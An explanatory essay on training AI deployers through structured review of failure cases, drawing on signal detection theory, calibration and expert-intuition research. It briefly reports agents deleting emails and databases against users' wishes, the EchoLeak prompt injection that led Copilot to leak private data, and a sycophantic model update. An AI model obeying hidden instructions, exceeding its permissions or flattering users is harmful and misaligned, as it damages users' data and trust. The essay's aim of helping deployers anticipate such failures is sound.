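# Teaching AI deployers through structured review of failure cases

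## The proposal and the argument behind it

Structured review of failure cases is a proposed way to train people who deploy AI systems. A group studies written accounts of AI systems doing things their users did not want, looks for the cause, and asks where the same thing could happen in its own operations. Hospitals have long reviewed deaths and complications in a similar way, and business schools teach management from accounts of real companies. The aim is to teach deployers to predict which uses of an AI system will go wrong.

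The closest public statement of the idea comes from people who promote collecting cases. A page on Partnership on AI's *AI Incident Database* describes the database, a public catalog of more than 1,200 reports of AI causing real-world problems, as a tool to help people "better imagine and anticipate these risks". A catalog can only train people who read it, and the proposal concerns how they should read it.

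### Who deployers are and what they decide

A deployer is an organization or professional that uses an AI system in its own work or service, while the developer is the company that built the model. A hospital that runs a transcription tool is a deployer, and so is a lone accountant who gives an AI agent access to clients' ledgers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account, while a plain chatbot only answers.) *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a deployer similarly, as any person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. A bank with a custom chatbot may therefore be both a deployer and a provider.

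Deployers rarely have any say in how a developer trains a model. They choose which system to use, what it can access, which data it sees and who monitors it, and they make most of these choices before they have seen the system work in their own setting. These choices matter a good deal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for tracing why agents fail, and one hazard it lists is giving an agent more privileges than its task needs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. Although the developer built the model, the user decided what it could access, and narrower access would have limited the damage whatever the model did.

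European law already requires deployers to work on their staff's judgment, though less strictly than it did at the start of 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure the "AI literacy" of their staff, meaning roughly the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, softened this. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, taking into account what those people already know and the context of use. Under the amended article, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. Lawmakers said that strict duties did not suit every kind of organization and burdened smaller firms. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas'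 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed dropping the direct obligation altogether, but the European Parliament kept it in the weaker "support" form.

The new wording does not specify how to train staff. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Act prescribes no format or certificate, and that workshops, courses and self-study can all serve. A monthly session on failure cases would presumably count, but so would an online course that staff soon forget. The law thus gives deployers a reason to train their staff but very little reason to choose training that works. Liability may give them a stronger reason, since the Bundesnetzagentur also warns that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, particularly where harm results.

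### Misbehavior, misuse and lack of ability

Misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its deployer did not intend and would not have approved, whether or not harm followed. People confuse it with misuse, where a person uses a system for a bad purpose and the system does what that person wants, and with lack of ability, where the system pursues the right task but is not good enough at it.

All three kinds of failure appear in one batch of entries that Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed for the AI Incident Database. Scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice to stage a fake kidnapping call (misuse). A delivery robot in Chicago reportedly crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass (lack of ability). An agent running on the OpenClaw software reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, despite commands to stop (misbehavior).

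A rough test is to ask what more skill would have done. Better vision would have saved the bus shelter, while a better voice clone would only have made the scam more convincing. The email agent had all the skill it needed to delete emails. (The test is only rough: a more capable agent might also have kept better track of its instructions.)

EchoLeak is harder to classify. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot, which had access to the inbox, would read them and reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. It looks like misuse because there is an attacker, but Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's real requests, which would be a lack of ability,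 or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories don't include the information needed to tell which happened.

EchoLeak still counts as misbehavior, because no organization running Copilot wanted it to give confidential data to strangers. The lesson depends partly on whether Copilot could not tell the commands apart or complied knowingly, which is still an open question. A better model may fix the first problem but may not fix the second. In either case, deployers can respond in much the same way, by keeping confidential data away from an agent that reads strangers' email.

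### What participants study, and where it comes from

A failure case is a written account, prepared for study, of one occasion on which an AI system misbehaved. Unlike the writer of a raw incident report, the writer of a failure case has reconstructed what the deployer knew and chose, and has decided what to tell the reader at each point. Near misses qualify and can be good teaching material. Safety specialists do not all agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses but found no consensus definition as of July 2025, while a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual damage, such as a death, serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights.

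In a structured review, a facilitator leads a group through a discussion of such a case in fixed steps and for a stated purpose. In a session on the email agent, the facilitator might first hand out the account up to the point where the user connects the agent to the inbox, and each participant would write down what could go wrong. The group would then read the rest and work out which condition made the deletions possible. Finally, each participant would name a planned use in their own organization where the same condition holds.

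The format borrows from two older ones, the morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference and the case method. An M&M conference is a regular hospital meeting where doctors review deaths and complications among their own patients. The treating doctor usually presents the case, and colleagues question what happened and what they should change. In the case method, best known from business schools, a class discusses a written account of a real decision. Students prepare the case beforehand, take the place of the person who had to decide, and defend a choice while the instructor guides the discussion with questions.

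Hospitals have their own patients to discuss. Deployers who want AI cases can use four sources, which differ a lot in what they offer.

Incident databases are the easiest source to access. The AI Incident Database is modeled on accident records in transport, and the OECD runs a monitor that listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. News reports are the next place to look, but they are hardly a separate source because both databases draw on them. A good news story adds people, motives and a sequence of events, but it usually lacks the technical record.

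Developers also publish their own reports. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began a series with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes incidents in its system cards, the documents it issues alongside new models. These reports can draw on evidence no journalist has, but the developer decides what to include. Fortune (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, as saying that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

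The best material for finding causes is the deployer's internal logs, which record the prompts, the actions the agent took through its tools, and the results. Ezell and colleagues note that the public databases do not contain these logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. A deployer that hopes to learn from its own failures therefore has to start saving records before any occur.

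### The argument in five premises

The case for the proposal needs all of the following.

1. Future failures will share causes with recorded ones.
2. The available cases show those causes fairly.
3. Reviewers who know the outcome can still find the cause.
4. Learners can recognize the cause in a new setting.
5. Better foresight changes what deployers do.

Each of the five premises sounds reasonable, but they are less likely to all be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. That figure understates the case for the training, because a premise can hold in part. If old cases help predict only some kinds of failure, the training can still help with those.

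The claim about shared causes is probably safer for causes in the deployment, such as access and untrusted input, than for causes in the training. Hidden instructions in a web page or an email can mislead agents from more than one developer, and so can an ambiguous request. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) argues that a planned use may share its risks with an incident that involved a different model, and that a system's intended use is a better guide to those risks than who sold it. But some causes lie inside the models, which change quickly. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively attributed this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial but may have done the damage in combination. A deployer who studies that episode learns that an update can alter a system's behavior overnight,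 but learns next to nothing about what the next model will do.

The cases can show causes fairly only if they include the important causes and indicate roughly how common each is. But a failure becomes a case only if somebody notices it and chooses to report it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogs 44 occasions on which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards. That count may mainly reflect how much Anthropic reported, but a class working through the catalog might conclude that Anthropic's models misbehave most. The compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private.

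Knowing the outcome of a failure makes it harder to find the cause. Once reviewers have read that an agent deleted a database, the permission that let it do so looks like an obvious mistake, and they overlook the many identical permissions that did no harm. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. AI failures are also hard to review because reviewers who want to know why a model acted often turn to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in ordinary language as it works toward an answer. Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. It may also be becoming less informative. Fortune reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehavior.

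Learners then have to apply the lesson to other systems. A manager who has studied EchoLeak may grow wary of email and miss the same weakness in a tool that reads suppliers' invoices, because people tend to remember what a case looked like. Written records do not help much. Kornilova and colleagues observe that incident reports describe the failure but mostly leave out what the system was for, while companies' own records describe the purpose but bury it in administrative detail. Trustible, an AI governance company, had a language model rewrite both as short statements of intended use before comparing them, partly to cope with the volume. A learner in a seminar has to do the same rewriting unaided. Learners can also see similarities where there are none. Ezell and colleagues relay the example of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle and similar harms, one involving unexpected braking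 and the other a misidentified stop sign. Someone who treats both as "the car crashed" will raise false alarms about uses that would have gone well.

Even if all of that works and deployers do see trouble coming, they may go ahead anyway, because the deadline is close or because the person who attended the session is not the person who signs the contract. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records developers' reports that the model deleted their files and databases without authorization, although OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. This is weak evidence, because the affected developers may never have seen the warnings, and a warning is much less thorough than training.

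The seminar also has to compete with monitoring for money. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its incidents, since in none of them did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs. A deployer with a small budget might reasonably choose monitoring over the seminar. But an alert does not restore a deleted database, and someone still has to foresee which actions should require human approval.

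## What it means to anticipate misbehavior, and how to measure it

Anticipating misbehavior means predicting which uses of an AI system will go wrong and which will not. People easily forget the second part, which makes training look better than it is.

### Six outcomes that training might change

Suppose the accountant who is thinking of giving an AI agent access to clients' ledgers takes a course on failure cases. Afterward, a researcher could check whether she

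1. knows that AI agents can fail,
2. can list more harms that they might do,
3. predicts correctly which particular uses will fail,
4. puts accurate probabilities on those failures,
5. changes what she lets the agent do,
6. has fewer incidents.

Awareness is the easiest of these to produce, though not everyone starts with it. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, interviewed ten people at Google who built prototypes with language models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms when writing prompts, compared with three of the four who had it. People have to think about harm to predict it, but knowing only that agents can fail gives the accountant no reason to worry more about the ledgers than about her calendar.

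Listing possible harms helps a deployer anticipate misbehavior, because she can't predict a failure she has never imagined. But scoring her on the list doesn't penalize her for including harms that never happen. She could list 40 harms for every plan, safe or not, and score very well without knowing which plan to stop.

A deployer anticipates misbehavior most plainly when she predicts particular failures. To measure this, a researcher gives her a set of plans whose outcomes only the researcher knows, including plans that went well, and asks her to predict the failures. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of measure over the more common one, the number of questions a person gets right with an AI model's help. A person may see that the model is about to get a question wrong and still not know the answer,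 so the more common measure misses what she has learned about the model. Assigning probabilities to failures also counts as anticipation, but only if the probabilities differ between the uses that fail and the uses that don't.

The purpose of anticipating misbehavior is to change decisions and reduce incidents, but neither result is good evidence of anticipation. The accountant may foresee the problem and go ahead anyway, or she may drop the agent because her insurer objects. Dropping it would also reduce her incidents to zero without any foresight. Incident counts also vary by chance. A firm that averages four independent failures a year will have two or fewer in about one year out of four, so one good year after the course is weak evidence that the course helped.

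### Hits, false alarms and d′

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to score this sort of judgment. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list applications from lie detection to jury verdicts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems. Both concern systems that are already running, but the arithmetic works just as well for plans.

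A hit is a warning about a use that goes wrong. A miss is a use that goes wrong without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning about a use that would have gone well. Two rates then describe the deployer's performance:

hit rate = hits ÷ all uses that go wrong

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all uses that go well

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on how well the deployer can tell dangerous plans from safe ones and on how readily she warns. If each plan gives her some unease and she warns when it passes a threshold, lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, she needs dangerous plans to feel more different from safe ones.

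The measure d′ ("d-prime") captures that difference. It is the gap between her average unease about failing uses and her average unease about safe ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z (NORMSINV in Excel) turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell the two kinds of use apart, and higher is better. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) used d′ to score people who sorted images into hazardous and safe. The safe images were necessary because calculating d′ requires a false alarm rate.

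### More wary but no more discerning

Suppose a deployer plans 100 uses of AI, of which 20 will go wrong. She reviews all of them before taking a course on failure cases and again afterward.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failing uses she flags | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Safe uses she flags | 8 of 80 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Warnings that are right | 8 of 16 (50%) | 16 of 56 (29%) |
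| d′ | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |

She is warier after the course but no better at telling failing uses from safe ones. If the organizers report only the hit rate, they can still say that the course doubled it. Her d′ fell slightly, but with only 20 failing uses the fall could be chance, so it doesn't show that the course made her worse. Her old d′ implies that if she had skipped the course and lowered her bar until she flagged half of the safe uses, she would have caught about 17 of the 20 failures. An instruction to warn more often would have had the same effect as the course.

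The formula assumes that unease follows a bell curve with the same spread for failing and safe uses, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers can't test this. They recommend ratings, say from 1 to 6. Each rating that could serve as the bar gives one pair of rates, and the pairs trace a curve. The area under the curve measures discernment, as the chance that she finds a random failing use more worrying than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the d′ values in the table correspond to about 0.77 and 0.72.

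Something like this may have happened in training against misinformation. *Bad News* is an online game in which players learn to recognize manipulative tricks, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories, by using them. Early evaluations found that players trusted fake headlines less afterward. Two critics re-analyzed the data and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from fake. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, followed up one of the exceptions, a study in India where everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the later set might just have been easier. They ran an experiment with 150 Indian participants, switched the order of the sets for about half of them, and found no improvement in discernment and no significant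 rise in suspicion.

Supporters of this kind of training disagree. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that the training improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that reading this analysis moved him toward thinking the training works. He still has doubts because the experiments come from one extended research group and might share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot.

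The misinformation research doesn't settle whether this kind of training mainly makes people more suspicious. Courses on failure cases give an extra reason for concern, because every case ends badly and participants may never see what safe use looks like.

The dispute also has practical lessons for testing such a course. The test needs safe plans as well as failing ones, and half the participants should get the two sets of plans in the opposite order. The safe plans must also look about as risky as the others. In the other exception, the true headlines were so well known that players rated them near the top of the scale from the start, which made the game's effect impossible to judge. A deployer's live decisions are a poor substitute for a test because nobody finds out whether a canceled use would have failed.

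### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Asking a deployer for probabilities reveals more than asking for a yes-or-no warning. She might not warn about either a plan with a 5% chance of going wrong or one with a 45% chance, though she would want to watch the second much more closely.

A deployer's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen. For example, about 30% of the uses she gives a 30% chance of going wrong should go wrong. Even professional forecasters can be poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

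Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, it is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the use went wrong and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2.) A deployer who knows only the base rate, meaning how often uses go wrong overall, can say 20% for each of the 100 uses and score 0.16. If the flags in the worked example count as flat predictions of 100% and the silences as 0%, she scores 0.20 before the course and 0.44 after it. She would have done better both times by repeating the base rate.

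If 20 of 100 uses will fail, a deployer who gives every use a 20% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated but hasn't anticipated anything. A colleague who says 60% for each of the 20 uses that will fail and 50% for each of the other 80 separates them perfectly, yet her Brier score is 0.23, worse than the first deployer's 0.16. The colleague only needs to be told to spread her numbers out, whereas the first deployer has to find out which uses are dangerous. Calibration alone therefore shouldn't count as anticipation, and researchers should report discernment separately from the Brier score, which mixes it with calibration.

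The Brier score also doesn't account for some errors doing more harm than others. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, show this with a disease that 20% of patients have, which is deadly if missed and easy to treat if found. One test catches 95% of the sick but also flags half of the healthy. Another catches only half of the sick and flags 5% of the healthy. Doctors should clearly prefer the first test, but its Brier score is 0.41 and the second's is 0.14, where lower is better. Declaring every patient healthy would score 0.20, which is also better than the first test's score.

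### When extra false alarms are worth accepting

The wary deployer might therefore be preferable if misses are harmful enough. If a false alarm causes 1 unit of loss, and a failure causes M more units without a warning than with one, then her 12 misses and 8 false alarms before the course add up to a loss of 12M + 8. Afterward, she has 4 misses and 40 false alarms, which add up to 4M + 40. The table also includes two policies that require no judgment.

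| Cost of a miss (M) | Warn about nothing | Before the course | After the course | Warn about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 56 | 56 | 80 |
| 8 | 160 | 104 | 72 | 80 |
| 20 | 400 | 248 | 120 | 80 |

The course does harm if a miss is less than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and it helps if a miss is worse than that. Once a miss is more than 10 times as bad, warning about everything works better still, and a deployer can do that without a course. A course that makes deployers more wary but no more discerning is therefore worth taking only when a miss is between 4 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If the course had taught her to catch 16 failures with her original 8 false alarms, the total harm would be 4M + 8, which is lower than her totals before and after the actual course at any value of M.

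Deployers who can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can start from the risk they would tolerate. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, use the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a miss is M times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worth giving when the chance of failure is above 1 ÷ (1 + M). A miss that is 19 times as bad therefore justifies a warning above 5%. The same deployer can sensibly use a low threshold for an agent that makes payments and a much higher one for an agent that drafts newsletters.

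The harm from a false alarm also varies. It is small if the company responds by having a person approve each deletion, and large if the company abandons the project. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists adopted two readings after learning that colleagues classified the same X-rays differently, partly because some were readier than others to see disease. To limit the harm from false alarms, they first went through all the images with a low bar for suspicion, then re-examined the suspicious ones with a high bar. A deployer could review planned uses the same way, provided they can tell real dangers from imagined ones on the second review.

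False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings, an effect the table leaves out. Wang and colleagues name this problem, alert fatigue, as one of the main ones in designing warnings. After the course, 71% of the deployer's warnings are wrong. If her colleagues respond by ignoring half of them at random, they will act on 8 of her 16 correct warnings and 20 of her 40 false alarms. They will prevent no more failures than when she gave 16 warnings and they acted on them all, but will take 20 needless precautions instead of 8.

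## Tacit risk judgment and whether failure cases pass it on

Experienced people in some older professions have tacit risk judgment, which means they can recognize danger but can't fully put what they go by into rules. A nurse, for example, may start to worry about a newborn before any test shows an infection. If deployers need this skill, a checklist won't be enough for them, which is one of the better reasons to study cases. But such cases are hard to write, because the writer has to pass on something that the experts themselves can't state.

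### What a written case can carry

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. Polanyi also thought that using explicit rules takes tacit skill, since somebody has to judge when a rule applies. "Give an agent no more access than it needs" is a good rule, but most of the work of applying it is judging what the agent needs.

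The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that people fail to put knowledge into words for quite different reasons, and divided it accordingly:

- Relational tacit knowledge could go into words, but nobody has written it down, perhaps because it is secret or because those who have it don't realize that others lack it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, like balancing on a bicycle.
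- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among other people, like riding that bicycle through traffic, which requires a sense of what local drivers expect.

Collins had encountered relational tacit knowledge in the 1970s, while studying laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None of them built a working laser from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one. One obstacle was the length of certain electrical leads, which some builders had gotten right without knowing it mattered.

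A failure case could carry a lot of relational knowledge if its writer talks to the people involved. An accountant who always runs an agent on a copy of the ledgers may think this too obvious to mention, but a good interviewer would ask what she does before she starts the agent. A news report or database entry rarely includes such detail.

Somatic knowledge is harder to teach this way. The nearest equivalent in a deployer's work is probably pattern recognition, such as a feeling that an agent's progress reports are suspiciously smooth. One description won't teach that, any more than a description of a face lets someone find it in a crowd. Learners might pick it up from many examples if they look at what the agent wrote and did instead of at a summary.

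Another kind of tacit knowledge is collective. A junior colleague who is told to "tidy up the ledgers" knows from having worked in offices that this doesn't mean deleting last year's. A deployer who gives an agent the same instruction has to notice which of these shared understandings she is relying on. Collective knowledge is therefore a reason to review cases in a group and not just hand them out to read, because colleagues who discuss a case can hear which actions each of them would have ruled out.

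### How experts recognize danger

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing fire commanders about how they chose between options under pressure. They mostly told him that they didn't choose between options. From these interviews he built the recognition-primed decision model, which goes roughly like this:

1. The commander recognizes the situation as a familiar type. With the type come the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, some realistic goals and a usual response.
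2. She compares events with what she expected. If they don't fit, she reconsiders what type of situation she is in.
3. She imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular place.
4. If it works in her imagination, she does it. If it almost works, she adjusts it, and if it doesn't work, she tries the next response that comes to mind.

Klein's best-known story is about a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have. The living room was hotter than a small fire in the next room would have made it, and the fire was too quiet for that much heat. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterward the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and he hadn't known there was a basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense.

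The lieutenant's knowledge of how ordinary kitchen fires behave saved the crew. He had probably never seen this kind of failure before, but he could tell that something was wrong at step 2 because his expectations were so precise. A course in which every case ends badly doesn't give participants this knowledge of ordinary events, so they have nothing to compare a strange one with.

Klein's model also describes people who have seconds to act. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026), an account of decision training for Scottish doctors, warns against reading the model as a claim that good decisions always rely on fast intuition. A deployer approving a new use usually has days, so she can treat her unease as a reason to look more closely by slower means, such as trying the agent on dummy data.

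### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuitions worked, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his studying people whose intuitions misled them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to locate their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care largely meet both conditions, but pundits who forecast political events years ahead fall well short of them. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust.

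To be regular, a cue must appear more often before trouble than at other times, but trouble need not follow every time. Good poker players still lose plenty of hands. *Macrocognition*, an overview of research on thinking in real working conditions, describes an investigation of train drivers who kept passing stop signals. Each signal had several lights and the red one was always on, so drivers could learn nothing from seeing red. Managers had assumed that the drivers weren't paying attention. The notice in many chatbots that AI can make mistakes is true, but it has the same defect because it appears under every answer.

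AI deployment partly meets the first condition. Wide permissions and text from strangers seem to be fairly regular cues, but a particular model's behavior can change with an update.

Deployment does worse on feedback. Suppose a deployer approves 20 new uses a year and one in ten goes wrong. She has two failures a year to learn from, perhaps months after she made the decision, and she may never hear about one of them. Her own decisions also distort what she sees. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was very good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. His feedback was quick and clear, but it couldn't show him whether his judgment was good. A deployer who cancels every use that worries her has a milder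 version of this problem, because she never finds out whether those uses would have gone wrong.

Someone who supervises an agent by checking its invoices every day finds out within minutes whether a suspicious one was really wrong, and may become very good at catching errors. Kahneman and Klein stress that professionals can have real skill in one part of their job and none in another, often without noticing where their skill ends. She and others may therefore trust her to decide whether the agent should also make payments, though she has had almost no practice at that kind of decision.

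Reviewing cases can supply feedback that the work doesn't, though it can't make AI systems more regular. If participants commit to a judgment before they hear the outcome, ten failure cases give the deployer in the example as many failures to learn from as five years of work. But in those five years she would also have seen 90 uses go well, and a course that covers only failures leaves out this more common experience.

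### What fluent users notice

Some people seem to have learned to notice when AI goes wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for such people among users who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. They sampled about 27,000 English conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and dropped two large batches of unusual ones, leaving about 21,000. They then used language models to rate how skillfully each user worked with the AI and to identify signs of failure.

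Conversations with the most fluent users contained at least one sign of failure 64% of the time, compared with 24% for the least fluent, partly because the most fluent users attempted harder tasks (an average difficulty of 3.1 on a five-point scale, against 1.5). The groups differed more in how often failures were visible. Among conversations with a failure, it was visible in 59% of those with the most fluent users and 12% of those with the least fluent. Fluent users refined their requests, questioned answers and pushed back, while the others mostly accepted what they got. More fluent users also succeeded more often in a statistical model that allowed for difficulty, length and subject.

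These results are correlational, and part of the correlation may come from the method, because the models rated fluency and looked for failures in the same conversations. When a user writes "that's wrong, try again," the objection is a sign of fluency and also makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof also didn't follow individuals over time, so the results can't show that anyone became fluent through experience, let alone through training. The fluent users may simply be people who are careful in general.

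These users also differ from a deployer in that they noticed errors in answers they had already received, in a chat where a mistake usually takes another minute to fix, while a deployer has to foresee errors in a system she hasn't turned on yet. Still, what fluent users do is specific enough that a facilitator could have participants practice it. Participants could get the agent's actual messages from just before the failure and mark the point where they would have objected.

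### Training that borrows experts' eyes

Trainers in other fields have tried to teach tacit judgment directly. The best-documented method for case review is ShadowBox, which Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised for a thesis in 2008. Klein and Borders (2016) describe it in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as what to do first or which cue to watch, and write down their reasons. Then they see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. Finally, they write down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

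The experts only have to say what caught their attention in this one scenario, because they find it hard to explain their skill in general terms. They don't have to be present at the training, so one panel can serve any number of trainees.

Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers. All of them worked through four scenarios in a day, but only 14 saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario those 14 scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, and the other 15 scored 73.6. Hintze didn't adjust for how well each group did at the start, so some of the difference may already have been there.

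Klein and Borders then ran two trials for the US military that trained Marines and soldiers to win civilians' cooperation instead of intimidating them. In the larger trial, Marines worked through four scenarios in about three hours, without discussion. Of these, 29 saw the experts' reasoning and 31 did not. Those who saw it picked the experts' favorite option 46% of the time in their first scenario and 59% in their last. The comparison group ended at 44%. Each scenario had three or four decisions, so the average trainee improved by about half a decision per scenario. Twenty of the 29 moved closer to the experts' choices and eight moved further away.

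The other trial gave the same scenarios to 30 young Army officers on tablets. Agreement rose from 48% to 58% in less than an hour, but the trial had no comparison group and everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

All three trials measured agreement with experts, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how this translates into performance on the job. They began with eight experts and dropped five whose answers didn't reflect the trust-building approach they wanted to teach. That is defensible for a course with a known aim, since the five had plenty of combat experience but little experience of working with civilians. But the trainees therefore moved toward an approach the trainers had already chosen, and the trial couldn't show that the approach was right.

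For AI deployment, finding the panel would be the hardest part. Hintze could require at least 15 years in the fire department, but nobody has been deploying AI agents for that long. A long career in software or compliance doesn't guarantee good judgment about them either, as the five rejected experts illustrate. It would be better to test candidates on past uses and keep those with the highest d′. Testing would also show whether anyone scores well enough to justify building a course around their reasoning.

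The method would suit the lone accountant, who has no colleagues to discuss cases with. The choice is less clear for larger organizations. Klein and Borders believe, though they have no data, that group exercises under a skilled facilitator teach more than ShadowBox does. They have also seen such exercises disappoint under mediocre facilitators, who had no guidance on how to judge trainees' answers.

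Tallentire and colleagues combined the two in sessions where groups of four to six doctors watched short videos of an experienced colleague handling an emergency, with pauses for discussion. After more than 40 sessions, most of the feedback was favorable, though a minority of learners doubted that the video added anything to an ordinary seminar. The evaluation collected learners' and teachers' opinions of the sessions but didn't test whether anyone's decisions improved.

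### Whether failures make better lessons than successes

ShadowBox scenarios don't have to end badly, and nothing in Klein's or Kahneman's work implies that the best cases are failures, so the proposal needs separate evidence for that claim. The cleanest way to get it is to tell the same story with two endings, one a failure and one not.

Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, tested whether people learn more from cases that include errors. The participants were 59 experienced firefighters who were training to command at incidents. One group studied cases based on real events in which commanders made mistakes with severe consequences. The other group studied the same incidents, rewritten so that the commanders made no mistakes. The firefighters who had read about mistakes were later better at identifying problems and choosing actions in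 a new task, although the researchers claim only "some support" for the idea.

Bledow, Carette and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from others' failures*, ran a similar experiment on management with 50 social science students, not working managers. Each student heard five recorded stories from fictional managers, which taught the same principles through either success or failure. In the success version of one story, an entrepreneur pays for market research, learns that students won't buy expensive coffee, opens in the city center and prospers. In the failure version, she skips the research, opens next to the university and goes out of business. The students then advised the head of an advertising agency on five decisions, and raters who didn't know which stories each student had heard counted how many of the principles the student used.

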